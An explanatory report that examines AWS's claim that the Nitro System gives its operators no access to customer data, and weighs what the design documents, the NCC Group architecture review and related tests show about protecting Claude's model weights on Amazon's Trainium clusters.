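# Amazon's Nitro no-operator-access design and the protection of model weights on Trainium clusters

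## What Amazon claims, and who could reach weights on a rented cluster

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computers in its data centers. Since 2017 it has built its servers around the Nitro System, which consists of add-in cards, a security chip and a small piece of supervising software. AWS says this system gives its employees no way to log in to the servers or read customer data in the servers' memory. Anthropic trains and runs its AI model, Claude, on a very large AWS cluster of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. An Amazon employee at a keyboard cannot copy Claude if AWS's claim holds there. If the claim is false, or covers less than it seems to, people outside Anthropic may be able to reach what is probably the company's most valuable property.

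### Model weights and why people would copy them

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers. To answer a question, the chips turn its text into numbers and combine them with the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model.

RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, explained in a study of how to protect model weights why it prioritized them over training data and code. The weights are a single set of files that holds the result of all the money spent on training. RAND, citing Stanford University's AI Index, put that spending at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (both long since overtaken). A thief avoids that cost but still needs chips to run the model, and RAND put the cost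 of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its internal layout), but might be able to work that out from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can take it back. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked beyond recall.

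The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a copy leaving a building is easier to notice than a stolen memo. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but if it rents those servers, the cloud provider is responsible for part of their security.

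According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies reported that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to extract the abilities of Claude and its main American rivals. The firms used distillation, in which a firm trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation requires no access to a server, so Nitro could not prevent it. But firms that put this much effort into approximating the models would presumably also want the weights.

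### A server that someone else owns

AWS rents out computers through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), using servers in buildings that Amazon runs. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes two kinds of computer inside each server. The main board holds the processors and memory on which customers' programs run. The Nitro Cards are small, separate computers that all network traffic, all storage traffic and all of Amazon's own commands must pass through.

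AWS owns and manages the host, which is the whole box. A customer rents an instance, a machine on that host. Several instances often share one host, and a program called the hypervisor divides the processors and memory among them and keeps them apart. A customer can also rent the entire main board, in which case there is no hypervisor. The customer controls the instance, choosing its operating system, holding its passwords and loading the weights. AWS and its operators, the employees who run and maintain the hosts, are responsible for everything outside the instance.

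On most such systems, someone with full control of the hypervisor can read the memory from outside, because the hypervisor allocates it. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori notes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Encrypting the weights on disk does not help much, because an ordinary server must decrypt them before it can compute with them. An administrator with full access could wait until the model was running and copy the weights out of memory.

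Under AWS's standard service terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to the servers, so they cannot inspect the hosts themselves. They can learn about a host only from documents, other people's inspections, or whatever proof of its state the machine can produce.

Project Rainier is a large example of this arrangement. Amazon says AWS built the cluster in collaboration with Anthropic, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips spread over several US data centers. Anthropic uses it to train and run Claude, so a working copy of Claude's weights has to be on hosts that Amazon owns.

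### The wording of the claim

AWS writes in its documentation, "By design the Nitro System has no operator access." It then lists three things that it says no person or computer system has a mechanism to do.

- Nobody can log in to a Nitro host. An operator has no command line on the machine from which to look around.
- Nobody can access the memory of an instance. For a model developer this is the central part, since a running model's weights are in memory in usable form.
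- Nobody can access customer data on encrypted storage, either on the host's own drives or on the network volumes that AWS calls Elastic Block Store (EBS). This covers the weights as files at rest. The word "encrypted" limits the promise for EBS: a customer who left a network volume unencrypted would fall outside it.

Hosts still need maintenance, which operators perform through a limited set of administrative APIs. These are fixed commands that the host accepts from authorized staff and logs. AWS states that none of them gives an operator, even one with the highest privileges, access to customer data.

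AWS also acknowledges that when a rare and subtle fault appears on a production server, its engineers cannot debug the machine in place. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate hardware. This slightly supports the claim, since a real restriction should cause some inconvenience, but it is still AWS's own account.

Amazon has more recently extended the claim to AI. It lists "AI model weights" among the things that the infrastructure operator must have no ability to access, and AWS applies the same language to data that customers send to an AI accelerator. An AWS blog post on AI sovereignty includes Trainium instances and covers every stage from training to inference, the running of a finished model. These extensions matter because the original three parts concern instance memory and do not mention the separate memory on an AI chip, which holds most of a large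 model's weights during use.

AWS also makes a version of this claim in section 96 of its service terms, which says there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read, copy or extract a customer's content on a Nitro instance. If that were false, AWS would be in breach of contract, but the customer's remedy would be limited. In its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous twelve months. A customer as large as Anthropic may well have negotiated better terms.

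The phrase "by design" refers to what the engineers set out to build, and an individual host can depart from that because of a bug, a manufacturing fault or a later change. In the same passage, AWS makes a stronger claim about real machines, that no operator "can bypass these controls". That follows from the design only if the machines match it and the design has no security holes. The claim is also hard to establish because it asserts an absence, so one forgotten debugging port would refute it even if every other interface were secure.

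### Six parties who might take the weights

RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many involve hacking, but others include bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, break-ins and compromised suppliers. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In the slide deck *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), another AWS vice president, asks customers, "Who are you protecting it from?" For weights on a rented cluster, that question has at least six answers.

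| Party | What the party starts with | Does the claim cover it on its face? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | A staff account and the administrative APIs | Yes |
| Technician at the machine | Physical access to the host | Unclear |
| Engineer who writes Nitro software | A hand in the code that hosts run | In part |
| Amazon as a company, or under legal order | Control of the design, the staff and the updates | No |
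| The customer's own staff | A legitimate login to the instance | No |
| Outside intruder | Stolen credentials or a software flaw | In part |

AWS plainly had the remote operator in mind. All three parts of its claim, and its account of the administrative APIs, describe what someone can do to a host over a network.

It is less clear whether AWS's claim covers the technician. Read literally, "any person" includes someone standing at the rack. But the safeguards that AWS describes alongside the claim restrict commands, and a person with tools does not need to send commands. Encryption should protect the data if a technician steals a drive. For other physical threats, AWS relies on ordinary building security. Its *Nitro System security in context* lists security staff, cameras, biometric checks, at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before anyone reaches the data center floor, and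 audited entry logs. These measures may be excellent, but unlike the absence of a mechanism for access, they depend on people following procedures, and AWS must let some technicians in to keep the data center running.

AWS says that its own teams develop the firmware on the Nitro Cards and can update it, along with the hypervisor, while customers' instances keep running. The three-part claim covers access to the finished system but doesn't address what the engineers who build it could put into it. Liguori adds that hosts run only tested and signed software, which an authorized deployment service installs, and that no employee can deploy code directly onto a host. That should stop an engineer who acts alone and in haste. But if a patient engineer got a harmful change past reviewers and testers, the change would reach the host with a valid signature.

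Amazon's claim about its employees does not necessarily cover Amazon as a company. The service terms refer to "AWS personnel", which most naturally means individuals doing their jobs. In the customer agreement, AWS undertakes not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also undertakes to disclose content to a government or anyone else only where necessary to comply with the law or such an order, and to tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it. This is broadly consistent with the service terms, which say that staff have no means of accessing content on a Nitro instance. But Amazon designs the cards, signs the firmware and owns the buildings, so it could in principle create a means of access that does not exist today, either by choice or because a court ordered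 it to. The claim does not rule this out, and people disagree about how seriously to take Amazon's own executives as a threat.

Amazon's no-operator-access claim helps against an intruder who steals an AWS operator's account, because the intruder should gain only the access that operator had. It helps less against another tenant of the same host who finds a flaw in the hypervisor, since that attack needs no operator. It doesn't protect against an intruder with a stolen Anthropic login or an Anthropic employee who misuses a valid one. AWS is open about this limit. Its standard agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity in its account unless AWS's own breach caused it. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats access by the customer's staff as a separate problem, which the customer can address by building instances that even its own administrators cannot enter.

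### The evidence and the questions it can answer

Wilson calls claims without assurance "veneer security" and lists the assurance AWS has offered: a white paper on the design in 2022, a review by the security consultancy NCC Group in 2023, a way for customers to check their instances in 2025, and a new component with a mathematical proof in 2026. Each answers a different question, and it is easy to assume that one establishes what only another does.

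The design documents can establish what AWS meant to build and whether a server built that way would leave an operator any route to a customer's memory. An expert review tests whether outside specialists can find a gap in the design, and the result depends on what material they had and how long they looked. A mathematical proof provides much stronger evidence but covers much less. It can show that a piece of software meets its specification in every possible case, but only for that piece and the properties written in the specification.

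Attack experiments test what a person can extract from real processors and memory. One successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a series of failed attempts does little to show that a system is secure. Attestation is a signed statement of the software a machine started with. It is the only evidence here that concerns a particular machine on a particular day, and a customer can make the release of its decryption keys depend on it.

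This is relevant to Claude only if Anthropic's weights are on the kind of machines AWS describes. That factual question about Rainier and its chips has to be answered from technical documentation and what the two companies have made public. Inspecting a server cannot settle whether Anthropic needs protection from Amazon itself, as opposed to a few of its employees, because that depends on incentives and on what Anthropic has promised.

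## Design documents: how Nitro removes the operator's login

### The administrator of a conventional server

AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that on a conventional cloud server, a guest, meaning a customer's virtual machine, runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When a guest attempts something that could disturb the whole machine, the processor passes the instruction to the hypervisor, which returns a permitted result. To provide guests with disks and network connections, the host relies on a general-purpose operating system, which often runs in a privileged virtual machine beside them. In Xen, the hypervisor behind the early generations of EC2, this management machine is called dom0, and Amazon ran a version of Linux in it.

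An administrator can log in to dom0 as on any Linux computer and use its commands for managing guests. In their 2011 paper *Lucy in the Sky without Diamonds*, Rocha and Correia tested how much those commands could expose. They set up a Xen server with one guest and played a rogue administrator with full rights in dom0 but no password for the guest. Working remotely, they copied the guest's disk and used a single command to copy its whole memory to a file. In that file they found the guest's login password, by searching for the password they already knew, and its web server's private key, by using an existing tool. The test ran on one computer and not on Amazon's servers, but EC2 had the same basic structure then. Model weights would probably be easier to find in a memory copy than a password, since they would fill so much of it.

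In their last attack, Rocha and Correia assumed a cloud where a server first proves to the customer that it runs a locked-down hypervisor with memory copying disabled. The rogue administrator let that check succeed and then moved the guest to a server without the protection. Locking down one host is therefore not enough if an operator can choose where the guest runs.

Cloud companies of the time argued that they kept administrators away from the hardware, had zero tolerance for snooping and logged all access. Rocha and Correia replied that their attacks needed no physical access, and that punishment and logs help only after the data has been stolen. Those two measures would also come too late to protect model weights.

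According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, AWS engineers eliminated dom0 by moving its functions one at a time onto separate hardware, and in 2017 the C5 became the first instance type that did not need it. AWS (2024) describes the resulting system in a white paper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, and says the system underlies all EC2 instances launched since the beginning of 2018.

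### The cards and the Nitro Controller

The Nitro Cards took over most of dom0's functions. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that also makes Trainium, designs the cards' hardware, and each card runs its own firmware, or built-in software. One kind of card handles the customer's private network, another the EBS volumes, and another the drives inside the server. The cards usually share a box and a power supply with the main board, and they connect to it through PCIe, the standard high-speed link for add-in hardware. They communicate with each other over a private network independent of the main board.

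On a server with a hypervisor, each card appears as many small devices, and the hypervisor assigns some of them to each instance. Data then moves directly between the instance and the card. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* contrasts this with general-purpose virtualization software, which processes customers' disk and network traffic on the same processors that run their programs and leaves traces of that traffic in memory and caches.

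Moving this work to the cards does not by itself keep operators out. The cards encrypt customers' storage and network traffic, so they must handle some of it in readable form. Someone with a login on a card might see much of the storage and network data that a dom0 administrator could see. The cards therefore have to be as closed to staff as the hypervisor, and AWS says they are.

The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the control plane, the AWS services that launch, stop and configure instances. These services communicate with the Controller through encrypted network APIs, and each may use only the operations it needs. A device that accepts network messages is a natural target for attack, because a malformed message can sometimes make a program overwrite its own memory. AWS says it has proved mathematically that the Controller's message-reading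 code is free of such memory errors for any input.

### Starting from a known state

Removing the login achieves little if someone can replace the server's software with a version that has one. AWS tries to prevent this by checking the software in a fixed order each time a server starts.

The Controller boots first, running code built permanently into its chip. That code measures the next piece of firmware by computing a short fingerprint of it, and compares the result with the expected value. The check then extends to later pieces. The firmware for the whole server, including the hypervisor, is stored on an encrypted drive attached to the Controller. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip for storing secrets, releases the keys that unlock the rest of the system only if nothing has changed. Otherwise the remaining data stays encrypted, and AWS takes the server out of service before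 it hosts any customers.

The Nitro Security Chip extends this process to the main board. It controls the board's reset pins, which it uses to keep the main processors from running anything until the Controller has checked the board's firmware. While the server is running, the chip also intercepts writes to the board's permanent storage.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) in some servers is another possible way in. Administrators normally use this small extra computer to control a machine remotely, even when its operating system has crashed. On a Nitro server, the BMC has a private connection to the cards. The Security Chip sits between the BMC and the main processor so that AWS can block the path between them on production machines.

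These checks can show that a server started with AWS-approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. AWS acknowledges that the start-up code must also work correctly, especially the part AWS cannot change after manufacture. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020) proved that the initial start-up code in AWS data centers is memory safe. This rules out a common and dangerous kind of bug, though memory-safe code can still produce the wrong result. AWS says its description applies to the most recent versions of the Controller hardware, so older hosts may start differently.

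### A hypervisor without a command line

After the checks, the Controller loads the hypervisor onto the main board from a read-only drive. AWS built this hypervisor from the open-source KVM and kept it small. It takes start and stop commands from the Controller, divides the processor cores and memory among instances, and assigns devices to them. It has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell where an administrator could type commands. It therefore lacks the places Rocha and Correia needed to enter their memory-copying command and save the result.

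AWS also keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's own address space, the range of memory its code can ordinarily refer to. This reduces what a bug in the hypervisor could expose by accident. Although AWS has removed the administrator's login, the hypervisor still controls the hardware features that separate one instance from another, so a version containing hostile code could presumably give itself access to a customer's memory. According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS reduced the hypervisor's power in 2026 on servers with its newest processors by giving one small component sole control over access to guest memory.

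Some ordinary features also need to copy an instance's memory. Hibernation, for example, writes that memory to disk. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, dedicated programs handle hibernation and snapshots, and they encrypt the memory end to end so that operators cannot read it. AWS gives no further detail there. Hibernation is the closest thing in Nitro to the memory copy that Rocha and Correia made, so a skeptical reviewer could sensibly start with it.

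### Components that wait for commands

On a production host, the Nitro components never start a connection to AWS's management services, a design AWS calls passive communication. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller over a private PCIe channel, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. Each carries out the command and returns a result. The control plane also requests logs and performance figures from the Controller at intervals.

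This makes faults and intrusions easier to detect. If the hypervisor or the Controller tried to start a connection, AWS would know that it had a firmware flaw or an intruder. AWS says the service would react to prevent harm and alert staff. An attacker who broke out of an instance into the hypervisor would find no network there and would probably set off an alarm by trying to reach the cards.

Passive communication protects less against an operator, who sends commands to the host and doesn't need it to initiate a connection. A host that only answers requests can still disclose whatever its APIs allow it to return, so protection against operators depends almost entirely on which commands exist. The rule also doesn't restrict the instance's own network traffic, so a thief with the customer's password could send the weights out through the ordinary connection.

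### Attaching an encrypted volume, step by step

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes, step by step, how the parts handle a routine request to attach a customer's existing encrypted EBS volume to a running instance. For a model developer, the volume might hold a saved copy of the weights. A data key encrypts the volume, and AWS stores an encrypted copy of that key with the volume's records. Decrypting the copy requires another key, which exists only inside the AWS Key Management Service (KMS).

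1. The customer sends the command, and the control plane checks that this customer may attach this volume. The data key is still encrypted.
2. The EC2 control plane reserves a device on the Nitro Card for EBS. The EBS control plane supplies the network details of the storage servers and the encrypted data key. Several services take part, and each can use only some of the Controller's APIs.
3. The EBS control plane sends the encrypted data key to KMS, together with the public key of the host. (Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.) KMS decrypts the data key if the customer has permission and has recently authorized the request. The data key is now readable inside KMS.
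4. KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with the host's public key, and sends it to the Controller over a connection that is itself encrypted. The key has two layers of encryption on the way.
5. The Nitro Card decrypts the data key with a private key that, according to AWS, no other host has. It keeps the readable key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and only while the volume is attached and in use.
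6. The Controller tells the hypervisor to give the new device to the instance, and the hypervisor notifies the instance's operating system that a drive has appeared. The key stays on the card, which encrypts each block of data before sending it to the storage servers.

The data key is readable only in KMS and on the card. The hypervisor and the main processors never handle it. An operator who copied the volume from the storage servers would get only encrypted data.

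The arrangement still depends on other parts of AWS. KMS is also an Amazon service, so it must block access by Amazon's staff as effectively as Nitro does. KMS also encrypts the data key for whichever host the EBS control plane specifies. If an insider could substitute the public key of a machine they controlled, KMS might deliver the data key to that machine. AWS presumably checks for this, since it treats the public key as the host's digital identity, but it does not explain how in its example.

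A customer can add a second layer of encryption by encrypting files inside the instance, so that the card handles only encrypted data. The key for that layer has to be available inside the instance, so the customer relies on Nitro to protect both the key and the loaded weights from operators.

### What operators can do

AWS's public documents mostly describe the limits of the administrative APIs. Redford and Kuan (2023) give a fuller account in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC Group's review for AWS. Operators use the APIs for defined tasks. Each request must carry a token that establishes the operator's identity and permissions. The token works only for the machines or other resources it was issued for, and it expires quickly. Quotas limit how many resources an operator can affect in a given period. The host also independently checks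 permissions before acting.

The design denies operators several abilities that administrators elsewhere take for granted. They cannot run arbitrary commands, install a special patch on one machine, or move a customer's data to another instance or environment. The last restriction should prevent something like the relocation attack of 2011. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, even during an outage, when engineers would most want one.

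AWS logs every request, including those it refuses, and continuously monitors the log for suspicious patterns. Its internal attack team regularly tests whether the monitoring prompts a person to investigate. No command on a Nitro host should be able to steal the contents of a customer's memory, whereas on a conventional server such a log might record that theft after it happened. The log is therefore a second line of defense in case AWS has overlooked something.

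A malicious operator could still cause disruption. Redford and Kuan compare the possible damage to a small hardware failure, in which a model developer might lose training time but not weights. Liguori similarly says that Nitro has no equivalent of "root", the all-powerful user on a Linux system. Outside readers cannot check these claims command by command, because AWS keeps the detailed API design documents internal.

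### How new software reaches a host

Operators cannot change a host's software directly, so changes must go through the release process that AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes. Engineers begin with a design document and a design review. At least one other team member or stakeholder then reviews the change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a special reviewing program. The AWS security team and EC2's engineers also review the security of significant changes. All code must pass automated checks that nobody can bypass.

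An automated pipeline then builds the software, tests it and signs it. The private key used for signing is accessible only through the pipeline, which logs every use of the key. A separate system sends the signed software to hosts in waves, region by region, and automatically restores the old version if the new one behaves abnormally.

AWS updates the hypervisor on a running host by replacing all of its code in place, and it describes the effect on customers' instances as nearly imperceptible. This helps security because AWS can fix a flaw without waiting for a convenient time to restart thousands of machines. But the software that protects a model's weights can also change in the middle of a training run without any action by the customer.

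The release process still depends partly on human judgment, because someone has to decide whether a change is significant enough for the full security review. Automatic rollback is good at catching software that malfunctions, but it might not catch code that secretly copied memory and otherwise worked well.

### Bare-metal instances

A bare-metal instance is a whole main board that AWS rents out without a hypervisor. The customer's operating system runs directly on the processors, which removes the risk of a hostile hypervisor reading the instance's memory. The Controller can still start, stop and reset the board through the BMC and the Security Chip.

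In the volume example, only the last step changes much. The card signals the main processor directly, and the operating system responds as it would on any server when someone plugs in a drive. AWS can also connect Nitro hardware to an ordinary Mac mini through a Thunderbolt cable and rent out the Mac in the same way. The Mac needs no physical changes, so the cards do not depend on a board that Amazon designed.

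The Security Chip is more important on bare metal because the customer controls the processors completely. Without it, a malicious customer could rewrite the board's firmware and leave malicious code for the next customer. A customer worried about Amazon has one less piece of Amazon software to trust on bare metal, though the cards and the firmware are still Amazon's.

### The cost to AWS when something breaks

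On a conventional server, an engineer can log in and examine a strange fault as it happens. AWS has given up this ability on production hosts. In rare cases, its operators cannot diagnose a subtle problem there and must work with customers, at the customers' request, to reproduce it on dedicated debugging hardware outside production. AWS says this can be less convenient but is the better trade-off for customers. It also says this restriction requires it to hold itself to the highest standard of testing before release.

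The debugging machines presumably allow access that production hosts lack, since debugging requires it. The design would fail if someone could pass off a debugging machine as a production host, or move a part from one to the other. Redford and Kuan report that checks in both the components and the environments prevent this. A model developer would be wise to reproduce a fault with dummy weights, since the no-operator-access claim is about production hosts.

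### What AWS says about accelerators and physical attack

The white paper says very little about AI chips. It says that some instance types include hardware accelerators, made by AWS or other companies, which the hypervisor assigns to instances. The hypervisor also recovers from hardware errors and performs other functions that the separate management channels cannot. In its article on confidential computing, AWS adds that instances interact with accelerators directly, through the same kind of pass-through connection they use for storage and networking. Neither account explains what protects the memory on the accelerator itself. In the 2026 slides, Wilson says that confidentiality extends across "AI accelerators by design", but does not describe the design.

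The white paper's discussion of physical attack mostly covers access to buildings and the disposal of old drives. AWS keeps control of any drive that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned the drive, using techniques from a US government standard. This protects stored files but not data in a running server, where a person with the right equipment might try to read it as it travels between the processor and its memory.

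AWS addresses that threat in the confidential computing article. It describes memory encryption as an additional defense against "physical attacks at the memory interface level" and says it was on by default for instances with its Graviton2 processors and for one Intel-based family. That encryption covers the main processor's memory. The PCIe link between the card and the main board may also be exposed. In the volume example, the card does the encrypting, so data appears to cross that link in readable form unless the customer has encrypted it first.

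Wilson's slides list protection against physical attacks among the functions of the Security Chip. The white paper's description suggests that the chip would help against tampering with the board's firmware, but it probably would not stop someone from tapping the memory of a server that had started normally.

### How far a vendor's documents can go

AWS's documents describe a coherent design and give a plausible reason why an operator would have no route to a customer's memory. Their claims are specific, which makes them much easier to test than a general promise to restrict staff access. An investigator could disprove them by finding a command line on a production hypervisor, a Controller that opened a connection, or a host that accepted unsigned firmware.

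Most of these tests require access to the host that customers do not have, so in practice AWS has to run them or invite someone else to. The documents also cannot show that the machines in the data centers match the design. For example, reading the white paper would not reveal a bug in the code that checks operators' tokens.

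## Expert review: what NCC Group examined in 2023

In the last quarter of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consulting firm, to review Nitro's architecture and evaluate specific claims about the administrative APIs. The work continued into the first quarter of 2023. Redford and Kuan, who prepared the report, describe several weeks of discussion and analysis, with more planning and review spread over several months. The report is dated April 11, 2023, and NCC Group published it on May 3 with a short notice, Redford's *Public Report* (2023). The report is about ten pages long and finds that the design supports every claim AWS put to the firm.

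### Interviews, documents and a shared screen

The consultants learned about Nitro mostly by interviewing several of the Nitro team's most senior engineers, including the lead engineer, about the design's origins, its goals, and how it behaves in operation. AWS also gave them documents and showed them material over a shared screen.

Some of the documents were public, such as the 2022 white paper and the proof about start-up code by Cook and colleagues. The five internal ones matter more, because outsiders cannot otherwise see them. The main one described the controls meant to keep operators away from customer content, how the APIs work, which attackers AWS had in mind, and which parts of the system must work correctly for the protection to hold. The others covered the early design goals, the keys EC2's internal components use to recognize each other, the contents of operators' access tokens,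 and the pipeline that deploys Nitro software. The consultants read all five on an AWS system and made no copies. Parts of the pipeline document were redacted.

NCC Group assessed whether the design, as AWS presented it, could support each claim. It ran no practical tests and did not examine in detail how AWS had implemented any component, so a claim could pass even if AWS had implemented the design badly.

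Starting with the design makes sense because a reviewer who began with the code of a system this large could spend months without learning whether operators have a second way in. Design flaws are also usually harder to fix than bugs.

### Seven claims and one verdict

AWS asked the firm to assess these claims about production hosts:

1. No employee of the cloud provider has any mechanism for logging in to a host.
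2. No administrative API can reach customer content on a host.
3. No employee has any mechanism for reaching customer content on a server's own drives or on encrypted EBS volumes.
4. No employee has any mechanism for reaching encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs access to the administrative APIs.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

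Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven claims. They explain each verdict in a paragraph or two.

NCC Group found that the design has no command line or similar interface where someone could log in and run arbitrary commands. It also found that nobody can enable or install one later, and that there is no exceptional or outside route to one. The consultants concluded that operators can interact with hosts only through the APIs, and that other AWS employees cannot use the APIs.

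NCC Group found that none of the APIs reads or reveals customer content, moves it to a place where someone could read it, or weakens its protection. AWS's internal documents probably helped most here. If the API design had included a command for copying memory, consultants who read the documents would have had a good chance of noticing it, unless AWS had left it out. NCC Group does not mention hibernation, the feature that writes an instance's memory to disk, so it is unclear whether the consultants looked at it.

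None of the seven claims that NCC Group assessed mentions memory, although AWS's public promise does. Memory has to fall under "customer content" on the host, and that claim concerns only the administrative APIs. If operators have no login, no API that reaches content and no way to install their own software, it is reasonable to infer that they cannot read memory remotely, and both companies presumably intended that inference. But it would miss any other route, such as a working debugging connector on the main board. AWS's public promise also covers its automated systems, whereas the assessed claims about login and stored content refer only to employees.

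Redford and Kuan explain that protection begins at manufacture, when each component starts from a secure initial state and acquires its identity. Their most ambitious conclusion, on signed software, is that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorized functions to the system. If they are right, the design would protect weights from the engineers who write Nitro's software as well as from the operators who run it.

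Interviews and a partly redacted document are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Code review catches mistakes more reliably than it catches changes someone is deliberately hiding. The consultants also rely partly on incentives, arguing that AWS employees have no business reason to access customer data and that such access would work against AWS's commercial goals. This is probably true of nearly all customer data, but a developer's model weights can be valuable enough to justify a very large bribe.

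The remaining verdicts matter less for weights, though some of the details are useful:

- For data on the network, the consultants were satisfied that no employee can get at the encryption keys or turn the encryption off.
- Operators' tokens last long enough for work to continue if the service that issues them fails, but not long enough for much misuse. The rules on who may do what go through the same peer review as the code, which makes it harder for an insider to quietly widen their own permissions.
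- The Nitro development team creates and manages the API log. The engineers best placed to plant a hidden command therefore also run the system that should record its use, although several levels of access control protect the log.

### What the firm did not assess

Redford and Kuan list four exclusions:

- EC2's control services in general
- the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro firmware and the software on the Nitro Cards
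- the cards themselves
- the physical environment and its security controls

The seven claims depend heavily on the hypervisor, the firmware and the control services. The hypervisor can in principle access customers' memory, and NCC Group took AWS's description of it as given. The firmware checks signatures when a host starts, so a bug there could let a host run unsigned software even if the release process was careful. The control services send commands to hosts and help deliver encryption keys. NCC Group read about EC2's internal key system but does not discuss whether an insider could have a volume's key sent to the wrong host.

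The review also did not establish whether a technician with tools could get weights out of a running server. Redford and Kuan considered secure start-up and the way the cards work together to some extent, but they left the security of these systems against a physical attacker to another study or excluded it altogether. No such study seems to be public.

The review's favorable findings rest on statements by AWS staff and on design documents as AWS presented them. NCC Group says it cannot vouch for the accuracy of that information or of the conclusions that depend on it, and cannot attest that the implementation matches the design. Every statement about how Nitro works refers to its design, so the finding that the APIs have no function for reaching customer content means that AWS did not design one.

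The review also covers only the system as AWS presented it at the time. NCC Group does not vouch for it against future threats, and gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether voluntary or compelled. (The German version, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (2023), mentions later changes but does not say whether they are voluntary or compelled.) In this caveat, NCC Group comes closest to considering Amazon itself, or a court giving Amazon orders, as the adversary. The caveat also matters because AWS routinely updates Nitro's software, so hosts today are running code that did not exist in early 2023.

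### How AWS describes the result

Liguori announced the review in a 2023 post with a headline about "independent affirmation" of Nitro's confidential computing capabilities. He calls the work an architecture review, lists all seven claims and refers readers to the report for its scope and method. He quotes the central finding, including its qualifier: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps". But he does not mention the exclusions. Later in the post, he praises the hypervisor's design, and a reader could easily assume that NCC Group had assessed the hypervisor.

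In a statement about its Digital Sovereignty Pledge, AWS wrote that the review confirms that Nitro, "by design", has no mechanism for anyone at AWS to access customers' data on its hosts. This is slightly broader than the claims NCC Group assessed, but it keeps the essential qualifier "by design".

More recent descriptions of the review are looser. AWS wrote that "third parties like NCC Group have independently validated our approach" when it announced a new part of the hypervisor in June 2026. In a slide deck from the same year, Wilson wrote that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims".

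Wilson's slide labels the work an architecture review, and "all" is accurate if it means the seven claims of 2023. But the same deck also includes claims that Nitro keeps data confidential across AI accelerators and that its Security Chip protects against physical attacks. NCC Group excluded physical security, and none of the seven claims mentions accelerators. Someone deciding where to keep a model's weights could wrongly conclude from the deck that outside experts had confirmed both protections.

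AWS has gradually dropped the report's qualifiers, though without misquoting it. A customer who reads only the summaries will think that NCC Group examined more than it did.

### Thirty days with Caliptra's code

A few months after the Nitro review, NCC Group did a very different kind of job for Microsoft, described in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023). Caliptra is an open-source security component that chipmakers can build into data center chips. It checks a chip's firmware and gives the chip an identity it can prove, so it does some of the same work as Nitro's start-up checks. Two consultants spent 30 person-days testing it, with full access to the source code.

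NCC Group found 26 issues in Caliptra and rated two high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Its *Public Report* (2023) counts all 26 as vulnerabilities, but Kisliakov and colleagues explain that the informational issues are not current vulnerabilities, so 13 is the fairer count. By mid-October, Caliptra's developers had fixed everything except one informational issue, whose risk they accepted.

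One of the high-risk flaws shows why it matters that nobody tested Nitro. Before Caliptra runs new firmware, it computes a fingerprint of the firmware to check that it is genuine. It does this on hardware it shares with the rest of the chip, and a lock is supposed to stop both from using that hardware at once. The consultants found a gap in how Caliptra checked that it held the lock, and found that Caliptra could read a result from the shared hardware while the rest of the chip controlled it. A malicious chip could exploit this to make Caliptra approve a clean copy of the firmware and then run a malicious one.

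Caliptra was designed to verify firmware before running it, and a reviewer who only interviewed the engineers would probably have heard the same. The flaw was in the details of how the code and hardware worked together. In a similar but less serious flaw, code meant to wipe memory did not always do so.

Caliptra's firmware contains hundreds of blocks of code in which the programming language's usual memory protections are switched off. The consultants could not review them all in thirty days of testing, so they concentrated on those an outside attacker could reach.

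A similar test of Nitro might well find far fewer than 26 issues. The consultants tested Caliptra at version 0.9, whereas Nitro had been running customers' programs for more than five years when it was reviewed. AWS also tests Nitro's software before release and has mathematically proved some of its properties. But the Nitro review excluded the code, so it does not show how many flaws the code has.

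### Private AI systems under test

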